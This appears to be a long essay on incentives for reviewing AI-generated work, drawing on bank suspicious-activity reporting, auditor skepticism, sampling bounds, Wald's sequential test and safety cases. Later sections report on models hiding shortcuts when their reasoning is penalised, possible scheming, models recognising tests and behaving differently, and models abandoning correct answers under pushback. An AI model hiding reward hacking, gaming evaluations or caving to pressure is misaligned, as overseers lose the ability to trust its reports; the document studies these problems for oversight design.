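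An office may already plant errors to measure its reviewers, and these can also keep reviewers alert by making faults less rare. Airport X-ray machines add images of fake weapons to real bags for this reason. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep a suitable threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. If 10 of the office's 200 weekly audits were of planted errors, the faulty share of a random selection would rise from 8.3% to about 13%, and the number of real errors found would fall by less than one a week.

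Planted errors also offer a way around the contracting paradox, because the office decides how common they are. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus of \$444 for each one caught is enough to make careful work worthwhile. The office pays the bonus on 4.5% of items, so it costs \$20 an item on average, however rare real errors become. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones. A bonus for every reported error would be easier to run, but it would also reward false alarms.

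The office can also hire more auditors. It would need 31 instead of ten to do 628 audits a week, the best number by the previous section's calculation. The extra audits would cost about \$86,000 a week and find 17 more errors, which is worth \$170,000, so hiring is justified if the new auditors are as good as the old ones. But hiring won't keep up for long if the amount of AI work keeps growing, because new auditors take months to train. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers already agreed that reading code line by line couldn't keep pace with what agents write.

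### Recognizing an overloaded reviewer

A high approval rate is the most obvious warning sign, but it doesn't by itself prove that the review is poor. The first check flags 1,080 items, of which 90 are actual errors. A perfect reviewer would reject those 90 and approve the rest, for an approval rate of 92%. A reviewer who rejected 90 items at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 7 or 8 of the errors. OpenAI's AI reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews, yet it rejected 90% of the overreaching actions in a test set.

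Changes in the approval rate are more informative, if the mix of items stays the same. If the office hands out flags in random order, the faulty share should be the same at the end of a shift as at the beginning, so an approval rate that climbs from 92% to 98% over the day means the reviewer has changed. Switching to the more suspicious check would raise the correct approval rate to 95%, so the office has to compare reviews of flags from the same check.

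Review times are also hard to interpret. If deep audits that normally take two hours start taking 40 minutes, the auditors may be skimming, or they may have learned to recognize a common false alarm. The clinicians answered the sinusitis alert in seven seconds because the question was simple. Short review times are more worrying when they have fallen as the backlog grew.

Planted errors can distinguish these explanations. The office could plant 100 faulty items in quiet weeks and 100 in busy ones, spread over several months. If reviewers caught 90% in the quiet weeks and 75% in the busy ones, the difference would be unlikely to be chance, but a fall to 85% would be too small to rule chance out. A reviewer who passes a test in training may also fail the same test six months later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) recommends testing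 people after long exposure to an AI system, because his research linked reliance on its answers to a reduced ability to notice even obvious errors.

The office should plant sound items as well as errors, so that it can tell whether busy reviewers now need more evidence before they flag an item (a higher criterion) or have become worse at telling errors from sound work (lower sensitivity). If their criterion has risen, more frequent planted errors with feedback may bring it back down. If their sensitivity has fallen, they need fewer items or more time for each.

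## Setting penalties that do not reward needless alarms

A reviewer who gets into trouble for every miss and never for a false alarm has good reason to flag almost anything. Suppose people do the review office's first check, and every item they flag gets a \$200 deep audit. Flagging an item takes about \$2 of a reviewer's time. Passing a faulty item costs the reviewer a penalty, but only if the fault later comes to light, which happens half of the time. If $p$ is the chance that the item is faulty and $F$ is the penalty in dollars, the reviewer gains by flagging when

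$$0.5 \times p \times F > 2$$

An audit pays for itself when $p$ is above 2.2%, and a penalty of \$180 makes reviewers flag items above exactly that threshold. With a penalty of \$4,000, they would flag anything with more than a 0.1% chance of a fault, because they would pay the penalties but not for the audits. If they judge items as well as the check in the earlier examples, they would send about 3,600 items a week to the auditors instead of 628. Auditing the extra items would cost almost \$600,000 and prevent about \$140,000 of losses.

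### Takáts's model of bank reporting

Banks face similar incentives. In many countries they must report transactions that look like money laundering to a government agency, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The authorities fine banks for failing to report, but not for reporting innocent customers. The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, worked out what happens when those fines are very high. His model follows a single transfer:

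1. The transfer is money laundering with probability $\alpha$, which is below one half.
2. If the bank pays to monitor the transfer, it gets a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is right with probability $\delta$, so the bank is never certain. A bank that hasn't monitored can't report, because it has no details to put in the report.
3. The bank either reports the transfer, at a cost $c$, or doesn't. A report can't convey how suspicious the bank is.
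4. The government decides how hard to investigate. It can try harder when there is a report than when there isn't, but it has nothing else to go on.
5. If the government proves that the transfer was laundering and the bank didn't report it, the bank pays a fine $F$.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 50% after a high signal and 1.2% after a low one. Ideally, the bank reports only after a high signal, and the government concentrates on the reports. In the model, the government's best effort is proportional to the chance of laundering. If it uncovers the truth about 50% of reported transfers and 1.2% of unreported ones, it catches 45% of all laundering.

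A large enough fine ruins this arrangement. Let $\beta_0$ be the chance of laundering after a low signal and $I_0$ the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transfer. The bank will report even the transfers it considers innocent when

$$\beta_0 \times I_0 \times F > c$$

If a report costs \$100, banks report every transfer once the fine exceeds about \$672,000. The government then learns nothing from a report, so it can do no better than investigate all transfers equally. It catches 10% of laundering, the same as if banks reported nothing. This is worse than having no fines, because the banks still pay for the monitoring and the reports.

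A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs \$50 a transfer, the bank won't monitor them unless the fine is at least \$62,000. So as fines rise, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the information Laffer curve, after the curve that shows tax revenue falling when tax rates get too high.

### Lower fines and a fee for each report

The obvious remedy is to reduce the fines. Takáts also suggests a period without fines for banks that have reported well.

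Sometimes no fine works. If software cuts the cost of a report from \$100 to \$5, for example, the bank will monitor only if the fine is at least about \$46,000, but it will report everything once the fine exceeds about \$34,000. Takáts proposes charging the bank a fee for each report, since every report makes the others a little less informative. In this example, a fee of \$2 would be just enough. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, because the fee is meant to change what they report, not to raise revenue. AI makes this case more important, since a model can write a report or an objection for a few cents.

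The office could cut its penalty from \$4,000 to \$180, or keep the penalty and charge reviewers about \$42 for each flag. Either change would make reviewers flag at 2.2%. Unlike a challenger's deposit, the fee would apply to correct flags too.

Takáts also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates harder when laundering does more harm, so it is more likely to discover an unreported transfer, and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report. Likewise, the office should halve its penalty if it doubles the chance of discovering a miss. But Takáts takes as given which transfers should be reported. In the office, greater harm would also justify auditing items that look less suspicious, so the right penalty could rise or fall.

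Takáts supports his model with American figures. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although the estimates he cites show little change in the amount of laundering.

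This matches the model's prediction, but so few annual figures can't establish the cause. Investigators had other priorities after September 11, 2001, and nobody can measure laundering precisely. Takáts calls the evidence scattered. His most direct evidence is a 2005 complaint from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports. FinCEN was concerned that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to stay out of trouble, whether or not they had found anything suspicious.

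### What happened in Italy

Better data from Italy suggest that pressure on banks doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't inspect, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mostly when the authorities had followed up with some action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. The increase included both high-quality and low-quality reports.

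This is good evidence that pressure can produce useful reports, but it doesn't refute Takáts, because in his model fines also help until they become too large. Gara and colleagues didn't have enough data to separate fines from milder actions, so their study can't show what very large fines would do. An inspection may also teach a bank what to look for, whereas a fine alone only gives it a reason to fear punishment. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or its financial intelligence unit, so they were assessing their own employers' inspections, but this also gave them unusually detailed data.

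*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) gives a less encouraging account of the years after a 2009 change in the Italian rules. Banks had followed a standard list of warning signs. Under the new rules, they were to use their own judgment about each customer, partly to reduce needless reports. The results suggest that false alarms rose instead. The study also concludes that misses fell, but it infers this from a theoretical model rather than a count.

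That model closely resembles signal detection theory, since a bank reports any transaction for which the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Reporting everyone is a poor deterrent in the model, because a would-be launderer is deterred only by how much the crime raises the chance of being reported. The same would apply to authors in the office if they find being flagged unpleasant. The first check flags 90% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, a difference of 80 percentage points. The more suspicious version flags 95% and 18%, a difference of 77 points, which gives authors slightly less reason to be careful.

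A cut-off midway between guilty and innocent transactions, a criterion of zero, deters the most money laundering. But when laundering is rare, it produces many false alarms. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues interpret their data as showing that the Italian system prioritized deterrence at the expense of accuracy.

The two studies are compatible, since one measures the effect of inspecting particular banks and the other measures the effect of a change that applied to all banks. Gara and colleagues also cite a comparison of the Netherlands and the United States after both moved to rules based on judgment. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where regulators relied on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States, where regulators relied on harsh sanctions. A comparison of two countries can't settle the matter, but the evidence is consistent with Takáts's explanation.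 Crying wolf is most likely when a miss brings a heavy penalty, a report takes little effort, and the person filing has no other way to show good faith.

### American reports today

American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN imposed more than \$1.3 billion in penalties that year, almost all of it on TD Bank. In 2004, its fines for failing to report totaled \$35 million.

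Most of the reports don't start investigations. Only 11.7% of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened in 2025 began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind these reports. The filing was usually a suspicious activity report. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that this means only about 275 investigations, while the industry spends an estimated \$59 billion a year on compliance. The comparison is somewhat unfair. It leaves out investigations that other agencies started, and 21.5 million of the 28.7 million filings are reports of cash transactions above \$10,000, which businesses must file whether or not they suspect anything. (Law enforcement has looked at only a small percentage of those, according to the congressional watchdog GAO.)

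Investigators use the reports much more after an investigation has begun. In 88.6% of the IRS's new cases, the main subject appeared in at least one filing, and government users searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times during the year. In Takáts's model, the government uses reports only to decide whom to investigate, and needless reports destroy their value. Needless reports do much less harm to an investigator who already has a name to look up. Over-reporting may therefore have weakened the reports as warnings while leaving them useful as records. Anthony objects that an investigator who already has a suspect could get a warrant instead.

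An AI oversight body could let reviewers note minor doubts in a searchable log without sending them to an auditor. It could then penalize reviewers only for flags that require someone's attention.

The Treasury has recently tried to reduce unnecessary filings. In October 2025, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, told banks that:

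- a cash transaction near \$10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a report
- they don't have to conduct a separate review of a customer after reporting them
- they don't have to file another report every 90 days if the activity continues
- they don't have to document a decision not to report

When FinCEN (2025) announced the guidance, John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, said that reports should help law enforcement instead of "overwhelming the system with noise". The guidance changed no legal requirement. The 90-day interval began as a suggestion in 2000, but people came to treat it as an obligation. Banks had little reason to question it, because filing an extra report was safer than risking a missing one. Treating documentation as optional reversed longstanding guidance, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious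 activity*.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change. If a bank has properly set up its anti-money-laundering program, regulators would take major action over how it runs the program only for "significant or systemic" failures. FinCEN acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. In Takáts's terms, the change would reduce the expected fine for an isolated miss but not the maximum. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the changes as proposals on October 26.

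Regulators have meanwhile continued to impose large penalties, including \$125 million against UBS Financial Services in August for willful violations. Banks may therefore keep filing defensively until they see how regulators treat honest mistakes. Neither the guidance nor the proposal charges banks for needless reports.

### Auditors who are punished for justified doubts

Takáts suggested that company auditors might also start to raise needless alarms, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had increased the penalties they faced. Experiments with auditors point to the opposite danger, that they will raise too few alarms.

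Auditing standards require *professional skepticism*, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing the evidence critically. A *neutral* auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, while an auditor who starts from *presumptive doubt* assumes some carelessness or dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise. In a 2009 review of the research, the accounting scholar Mark Nelson preferred a definition closer to presumptive doubt.

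The difference is mainly in the burden of proof. An auditor who starts from doubt will catch more false figures but also question more true ones, unless the doubt leads to better evidence. An auditor can start from doubt in some areas and not others. American and international standards require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, but not to presume that its managers are dishonest in general. This is sensible if fraud is more common in revenue than elsewhere in the accounts.

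Auditors have to please their supervisors as well as meet the standards. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Joseph Brazel, Scott Jackson, Tammie Schaefer and Bryan Stewart asked experienced auditors to evaluate a subordinate who had noticed something odd in a client's accounts and spent extra time investigating it. The doubt was equally justified in every version of the scenario, but the investigation uncovered a misstatement in some versions and found the accounts correct in others. They rated the subordinate lower when the accounts were correct. A 2019 replication found the same result, and the remedy it tested did not eliminate the effect.

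These were ratings of described cases, and supervisors in real firms know more about the people they evaluate. But the same mistake appears in other fields. In experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), people thought worse of a surgeon's decision to operate if the patient died, even though they knew exactly what the surgeon had known beforehand.

At the best threshold, the office runs 628 deep audits a week, and 553 of them find nothing. If auditors lose credit in their ratings for each audit that finds nothing, their safest course is to audit only items that are more likely faulty than not. They would then do 41 audits a week, and the weekly benefit of auditing would fall from \$624,000 to \$266,000.

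Banks raise too many alarms and auditors too few, largely because of who bears the burden of a false one. A bank's needless report wastes the time of a government analyst the bank will probably never meet, while an auditor's fruitless investigation uses up the supervisor's budget and annoys the client. If a developer's review team delays a product its managers want to release whenever it flags a problem, it is in the auditor's position and may well flag too little. An outside evaluator who is blamed for every missed danger but never for a delay is closer to the bank's position. An oversight body should find out which of these pressures is stronger before it adds a new penalty.

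### A penalty that hid what it was meant to reduce

AI training also uses rewards and penalties, and the small Gemini training run mentioned in the first section shows how a penalty can backfire. According to Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

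Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalized a model for writing that it intended to cheat on coding tasks, it learned not to write this but often kept cheating. They advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

In each of these cases, the penalty changed what people could see more reliably than it changed the underlying problem. Banks can be fined for not reporting, so they report too much. The auditors' supervisors discouraged investigations that found nothing, even when they were justified. When models were penalized for mentioning shortcuts in their written reasoning, they mentioned fewer of them.

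The comparison has limits. Takáts's bank calculates its expected fine, while training adjusts a model's parameters without the model having to foresee or intend anything. The bank reports on its customers and the auditor on a client, whereas the model's reasoning was about its own behavior. Google's example is a single small run, and OpenAI's experiments covered only coding tasks. Neither shows directly whether AI overseers flag too much when they lose reward only for misses. A simpler argument for that conclusion is that an overseer trained with a penalty for misses but none for false alarms gets the best possible score by rejecting everything.

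The example is most useful to an oversight body that relies on people to report their own mistakes. Suppose the body finds one in five concealed faults and fines the author \$5,000 for each. Concealing a fault then costs the author \$1,000 on average, so the penalty for a fault the author admits should be well below \$1,000. Regulators sometimes punish concealment separately. In July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, New York's financial regulator fined Swedbank \$50 million for withholding information from it, not for the bank's failures to prevent money laundering.

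### Scoring reviewers on both kinds of mistake

A simple points system would give the office's reviewers the right incentive. A deep audit costs \$200 and prevents a \$10,000 loss when it finds an error, so the office could take away one point for each flag and award 50 points for each error that an audit finds. Because audits find 90% of faults, flagging an item earns points on average when

$$0.9 \times p \times 50 > 1$$

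which is the same 2.2% trigger as before. If all the reviewers together flag at that level, they earn about 3,100 points a week. If they are as suspicious as the stricter check, they earn about 2,400, and if they flag everything they lose 5,500. If they never flag anything, they earn nothing. The office doesn't need to discover any misses to use this system, but it should assign items at random so that nobody gets more faulty ones than their colleagues.

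The office should award more points for finding an error when the stakes are higher. If a missed error cost \$1 million, the office should award 5,000 points for finding one and expect many more flags. It should still deduct points for each flag, because otherwise reviewers would have no reason to leave anything out, and the most dangerous items could be overlooked among the rest.

Points are fair only over many items. A reviewer who flags 50 items right at the 2.2% trigger has a 36% chance that the audits will find no faults, although every flag was justified. A supervisor should therefore judge a single decision by what the reviewer knew at the time. The best way is to grade the decision before the audit result arrives, or to give the file to a colleague who doesn't know the result. Supervisors shouldn't penalize a reviewer for passing an item that looked sound but later turned out to be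 faulty.

This requires a record of the reviewer's reasons. Under the Treasury's guidance, a bank that doesn't document its decisions not to report saves time, but it may later struggle to show that a decision was reasonable. But if the office demands reasons only for passing an item, reviewers will flag items to avoid the paperwork. The office should ask for one or two sentences whether the reviewer passes or flags the item. These should mention something specific to the item, or reviewers will soon paste in the same justification every time.

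Reviewers also need to learn what happened to the items they flagged. Banks have often had little idea which of their reports were useful, and even FinCEN gets limited information from the agencies that use them, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. In March 2025 the IRS announced a program to give banks more feedback. The office can give feedback more easily because its audits produce an answer within days. It could send each reviewer a monthly list of the items they flagged, what the audits found, and any errors later found in items they passed. When an audit finds nothing, the list should show whether the doubt was reasonable, so that a reviewer who was right to ask doesn't mistake the result for a reprimand.

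## Deciding when an audit is finished

Suppose an auditor is examining an AI-written summary of medical research. The auditor confirms that a cited study exists and supports the sentence that cites it. But the study's data might be wrong, the database that listed it might be out of date, and the auditor might have misread a table. Each answer to these doubts is a new statement that somebody can question, so an audit that continues until nobody has questions might never end.

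The office can use the same calculation to decide whether to open a deep audit and when to stop. A flagged item has an 8.3% chance of being faulty. If a deep audit that catches 90% of faults finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.9%. A second audit would cost \$200 and prevent about \$81 of losses on average, so the office should release the item. A second audit would be worth its cost only if the item had started with more than about an 18% chance of being faulty.

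If a missed error cost \$1 million, the same arithmetic would justify auditing each flagged item three times and then releasing it. That assumes each audit catches 90% of what the previous ones missed, which is optimistic, because a fault that survives one audit is probably hard to see. When the stakes are high, a different kind of audit is usually more useful than repeating the same one.

### Sorting the remaining doubts

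Most audits reach a point where several doubts remain. How auditors should handle each one depends on whether a test could settle it and whether the answer would matter.

| Doubt | Example | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named test could settle it | The cited study may not support the summary | Run the test, if it is worth its cost |
| No available test could settle it | The model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking | Limit where and how people use the model, or accept the doubt openly |
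| It is too small to change the decision | The summary may misspell an author's name | Record it and move on |

People who want the audit to continue should be able to name the test they want to run and say which result would change the decision. If they can't, more auditing won't help, although their doubt may still be a good reason to restrict the model. The office openly accepts a doubt, which is then called a *residual doubt*, when a named person with the authority to accept it writes down the doubt and why the office is going ahead anyway.

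A developer in a hurry has an incentive to misuse these categories by calling an expensive test unavailable or a large doubt small. The record should therefore include the cost of any test the office decided against and a rough estimate of the harm if the doubt is justified.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the office examines 600 randomly chosen unflagged items and finds no serious error. If a share $r$ of all unflagged items were faulty, the chance of drawing 600 sound ones would be $(1-r)^{600}$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.5%, so the office can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.5%. For a clean sample of $n$ items, when the audit catches a share $d$ of errors, the bound is roughly

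$$r < \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If the audit catches only 90% of errors, 600 clean items therefore give a bound of 0.56%. Halving the bound doubles the sample.

| Bound the office wants | Clean items needed, at 90% detection | Cost at \$200 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 667 | \$133,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,333 | \$667,000 |
| 0.01% | 33,333 | \$6.7 million |
| 1 in a million | 3.3 million | \$667 million |

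The right sample size depends on the decision it informs. Auditing every unflagged item would pay only if more than 2.2% of them were faulty, and a sample of 150 with no faults is enough to rule that out. Examining those 150 costs \$30,000. Examining another 450 would cost \$90,000 more and almost certainly wouldn't change the decision.

A sample can also contain an error even when the true error rate is acceptably low. The true rate in the example is 0.11%, so a sample of 600 has only about a 55% chance of containing no errors. One error raises the bound from 0.56% to about 0.88%, still far below 2.2%. The office mustn't keep drawing new samples until one has no errors and then report only that one.

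Engineers of safety-critical software have long known that sampling can't exclude rare catastrophes. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of airliners, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Engineers can test less because they start with good reasons to believe that the system has no critical faults. If they are already 95% confident of that, a period of testing without failures justifies expecting a further failure-free period ten times as long. They also need assurance at first for only a few aircraft over a few months, and can build on that experience. Together, these arguments might reduce the testing to about 10,000 hours.

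But Bloomfield and Rushby base that initial confidence on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large AI model. A random sample of ordinary work also shows little about what an attacker could make the model do.

### Wald's sequential test

Fixing the sample size in advance wastes effort when the answer becomes obvious early. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that examines items one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough (*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, 1945).

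Suppose a new model starts supplying work to the office. If 1% of its items are faulty, as usual, the office will treat them like any others. If 5% are faulty, it will hold them all, because that is above the 4.8% blocking threshold. Before the audit starts, the office sets two error rates at 5% each: $\alpha$, the chance of rejecting a model whose true fault rate is 1%, and $\beta$, the chance of accepting one whose true fault rate is 5%.

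The office then tracks how much more probable its results would be at a fault rate of 5% than at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each faulty item multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each sound item multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The office stops when the ratio reaches either limit:

$$\text{reject at } \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=19, \qquad \text{accept at } \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}=\frac{1}{19}$$

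If the audit finds no faults, it accepts the model after 72 items. Each fault postpones acceptance by about 40 items. The audit rejects the model if it finds two faults in the first eight items or three in the first 48.

A test with a fixed sample and the same error rates would need 181 items. Wald's test needs about 110 on average if the true rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. The average is highest, about 165 items, when the true rate is around 2.5%. Any single run can take longer, so the office should set a maximum and decide in advance what happens if a run reaches it, which means deciding who bears the burden of proof.

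The test also lets the office look at the results after every item. With an ordinary test, an office that keeps checking and stops at the first alarming result will reject sound models far more often than the stated error rate. Wald's test doesn't make rare faults easier to exclude, though. With the same error rates, distinguishing a fault rate of one in a million from one in ten million still takes more than three million clean items.

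### How safety engineers handle objections

Many doubts about a whole AI system concern the argument that it is safe rather than its failure rate. The developer might have overlooked a way for the system to cause harm, or a test might not measure what the developer thinks it does. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for safety cases, has rules for closing such doubts.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain the procedure. Anyone with a doubt attaches it to the claim, argument or piece of evidence it concerns. Until somebody investigates, that part of the case counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on it. The investigator either dismisses the doubt as unwarranted or sharpens it into a *defeater*, a specific objection with its own supporting argument. The defeater can then have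 one of three outcomes:

- The developer refutes it, for example with counter-evidence or by attacking a step in its argument. It stays in the record so that later reviewers with the same worry can find the answer.
- The objection holds up, and the developer has to change the safety case and perhaps the system too.
- The objection holds up but the flaw is insignificant, so the developer accepts it as a residual doubt.

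Each reply in an exchange between a critic and a developer should raise a new consideration, and usually it should attack a particular step in the other side's argument. If the developer says "the system is safe", the critic answers "no, it isn't", and the developer replies "yes, it is", they have made no progress.

The work is finished when the case is *indefeasible*, meaning that the reviewers have dealt with every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a doubt as significant if its risk alone exceeds the threshold for concern, and the developer must remove or reduce it. Minor doubts can remain, but because they can add up, their combined risk must stay below the threshold. Ten might be acceptable, for example, while a hundred would be too many. Some doubts, such as a program's warnings about coding style, are negligible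 however many there are.

This is a good stopping rule, but it relies on people to judge which doubts are credible, and a developer who wants to release a product may judge generously. Calculating confidence numerically doesn't remove that problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI system couldn't help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, yet 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. Oddly, deleting a component raises the confidence calculated by the methods behind this result. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these methods for general use, in favor of new ones that account for how the components support one another.

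Barrett and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, which is to rank the doubts. A developer should start with those that are likely to prove valid, would weaken the argument most and are easy to investigate.

Even one round of thorough review takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. It examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind had argued that the model would need both a good understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that it didn't have both. One premise of the argument was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

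The reviewers answered with two past incidents, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than \$460 million in under an hour. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the \$1 billion that the reviewers set as severe, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeds it. Google had also listed some doubts of its own and said that its case would still hold in the near future. It didn't say how large those risks were or why they should be accepted, so they didn't qualify as residual doubts.

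It was unclear whether Google had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research, which would call for less rigor. An audit can finish early if reviewers have already found sufficient grounds to reject the case. The reviewers say that, with closer contact with Google, they could have rejected this one quickly on grounds they found early and asked for the missing information.

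### When a model may know about the test

Some models can tell a test from real use, which puts good test results in doubt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's work, and that a test exposes 90% of such models. A clean result lowers the chance to 0.1%. But if 80% of such models would recognize the test and avoid sabotage during it, the test exposes only 18% of them, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.82%. Repeating the test adds little, because a model that recognized it once will probably do so again.

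Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave because it has realized that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that knows it is being tested can still misunderstand what the tester wants. OpenAI found that one of its models reasoned so elaborately about how it might be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test.

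Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that test awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, both released in 2025. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the head of Apollo Research, Anthropic tried suppressing some of the internal features that had become more prominent in Sonnet 4.5 during alignment training. Many of these features were connected with test awareness.

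Early in 2026, Apollo tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no extreme misbehavior, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the conclusion that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments". Apollo was right not to treat its clean results as reassuring, and more of the same tests wouldn't have settled the doubt. Anthropic's analysis, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, found that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't say so. METR recommended studying the problem further when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the model, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

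Evaluators have since made their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of Claude Code, with tasks taken from their own staff's use of the tool. Models asked to tell the simulated sessions from real ones did little better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still pick out the sessions designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research, and none committed sabotage in those sessions. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might not catch a model that sabotages work only when it is very confident of getting away with it.

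They also usefully distinguish suspicious surroundings from suspicious tasks. A fake-looking file exists only in the test, so it can make a model behave differently than it would in real use. If an unusual request makes a model suspect a test, the same request should also make it suspicious in real use, so the test may still predict what it would do, provided people really make such requests.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had an AI tester draft several versions of each step in a simulated scenario. A copy of the model under test criticized the drafts and chose the one that looked most like real use. Afterwards, the model compared the finished session with a real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulation as more realistic about half the time.

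| Model | Ordinary test judged more realistic | Refined test judged more realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The gap is still large, but this comparison probably overstates the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. With similar computing power, longer ordinary tests uncovered more bad behavior than the realistic ones did. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend longer tests for finding as much misbehavior as possible in current models, which rarely seem to game tests. They recommend realistic tests for anyone worried that a model might.

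It is also uncertain how much models change their behavior when they are aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes experiments in which manipulating this awareness shifted models' behavior by different amounts and in different directions. In one 2026 experiment on open-weight models, adding or removing remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on their answers. The possibility that a model knew it was being tested is therefore a legitimate reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't make the result worthless.

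Some evidence is less vulnerable to this doubt. Records of real use are the most direct, if the monitoring works. Testers can also suppress a model's internal signs that it is aware of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. Testers can also train a model to misbehave only outside tests and see whether the audit exposes it. None of these methods can rule out a model that hides its intentions well enough, so some doubt will remain. An oversight body can respond with limits that work whatever the model intends, such as a sandbox. It might accept the doubt for a sandboxed coding agent but not for one that maintains the monitoring software.

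### Whether another round of questions helps

Asking a model to reconsider is the easiest way to prolong an audit, but it can make the answers worse. *Are You Sure?* (2023) tested this in its FlipFlop experiment. A simulated user asked a model to classify something, challenged the answer with a remark like "Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. Across ten models, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. The challenge contained no evidence, so the models had no good reason to change a correct answer.

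Those models are long out of date, but newer ones can also give in to users. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' realistic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 tended to abandon their own assessment and agree when a sympathetic user pushed back once.

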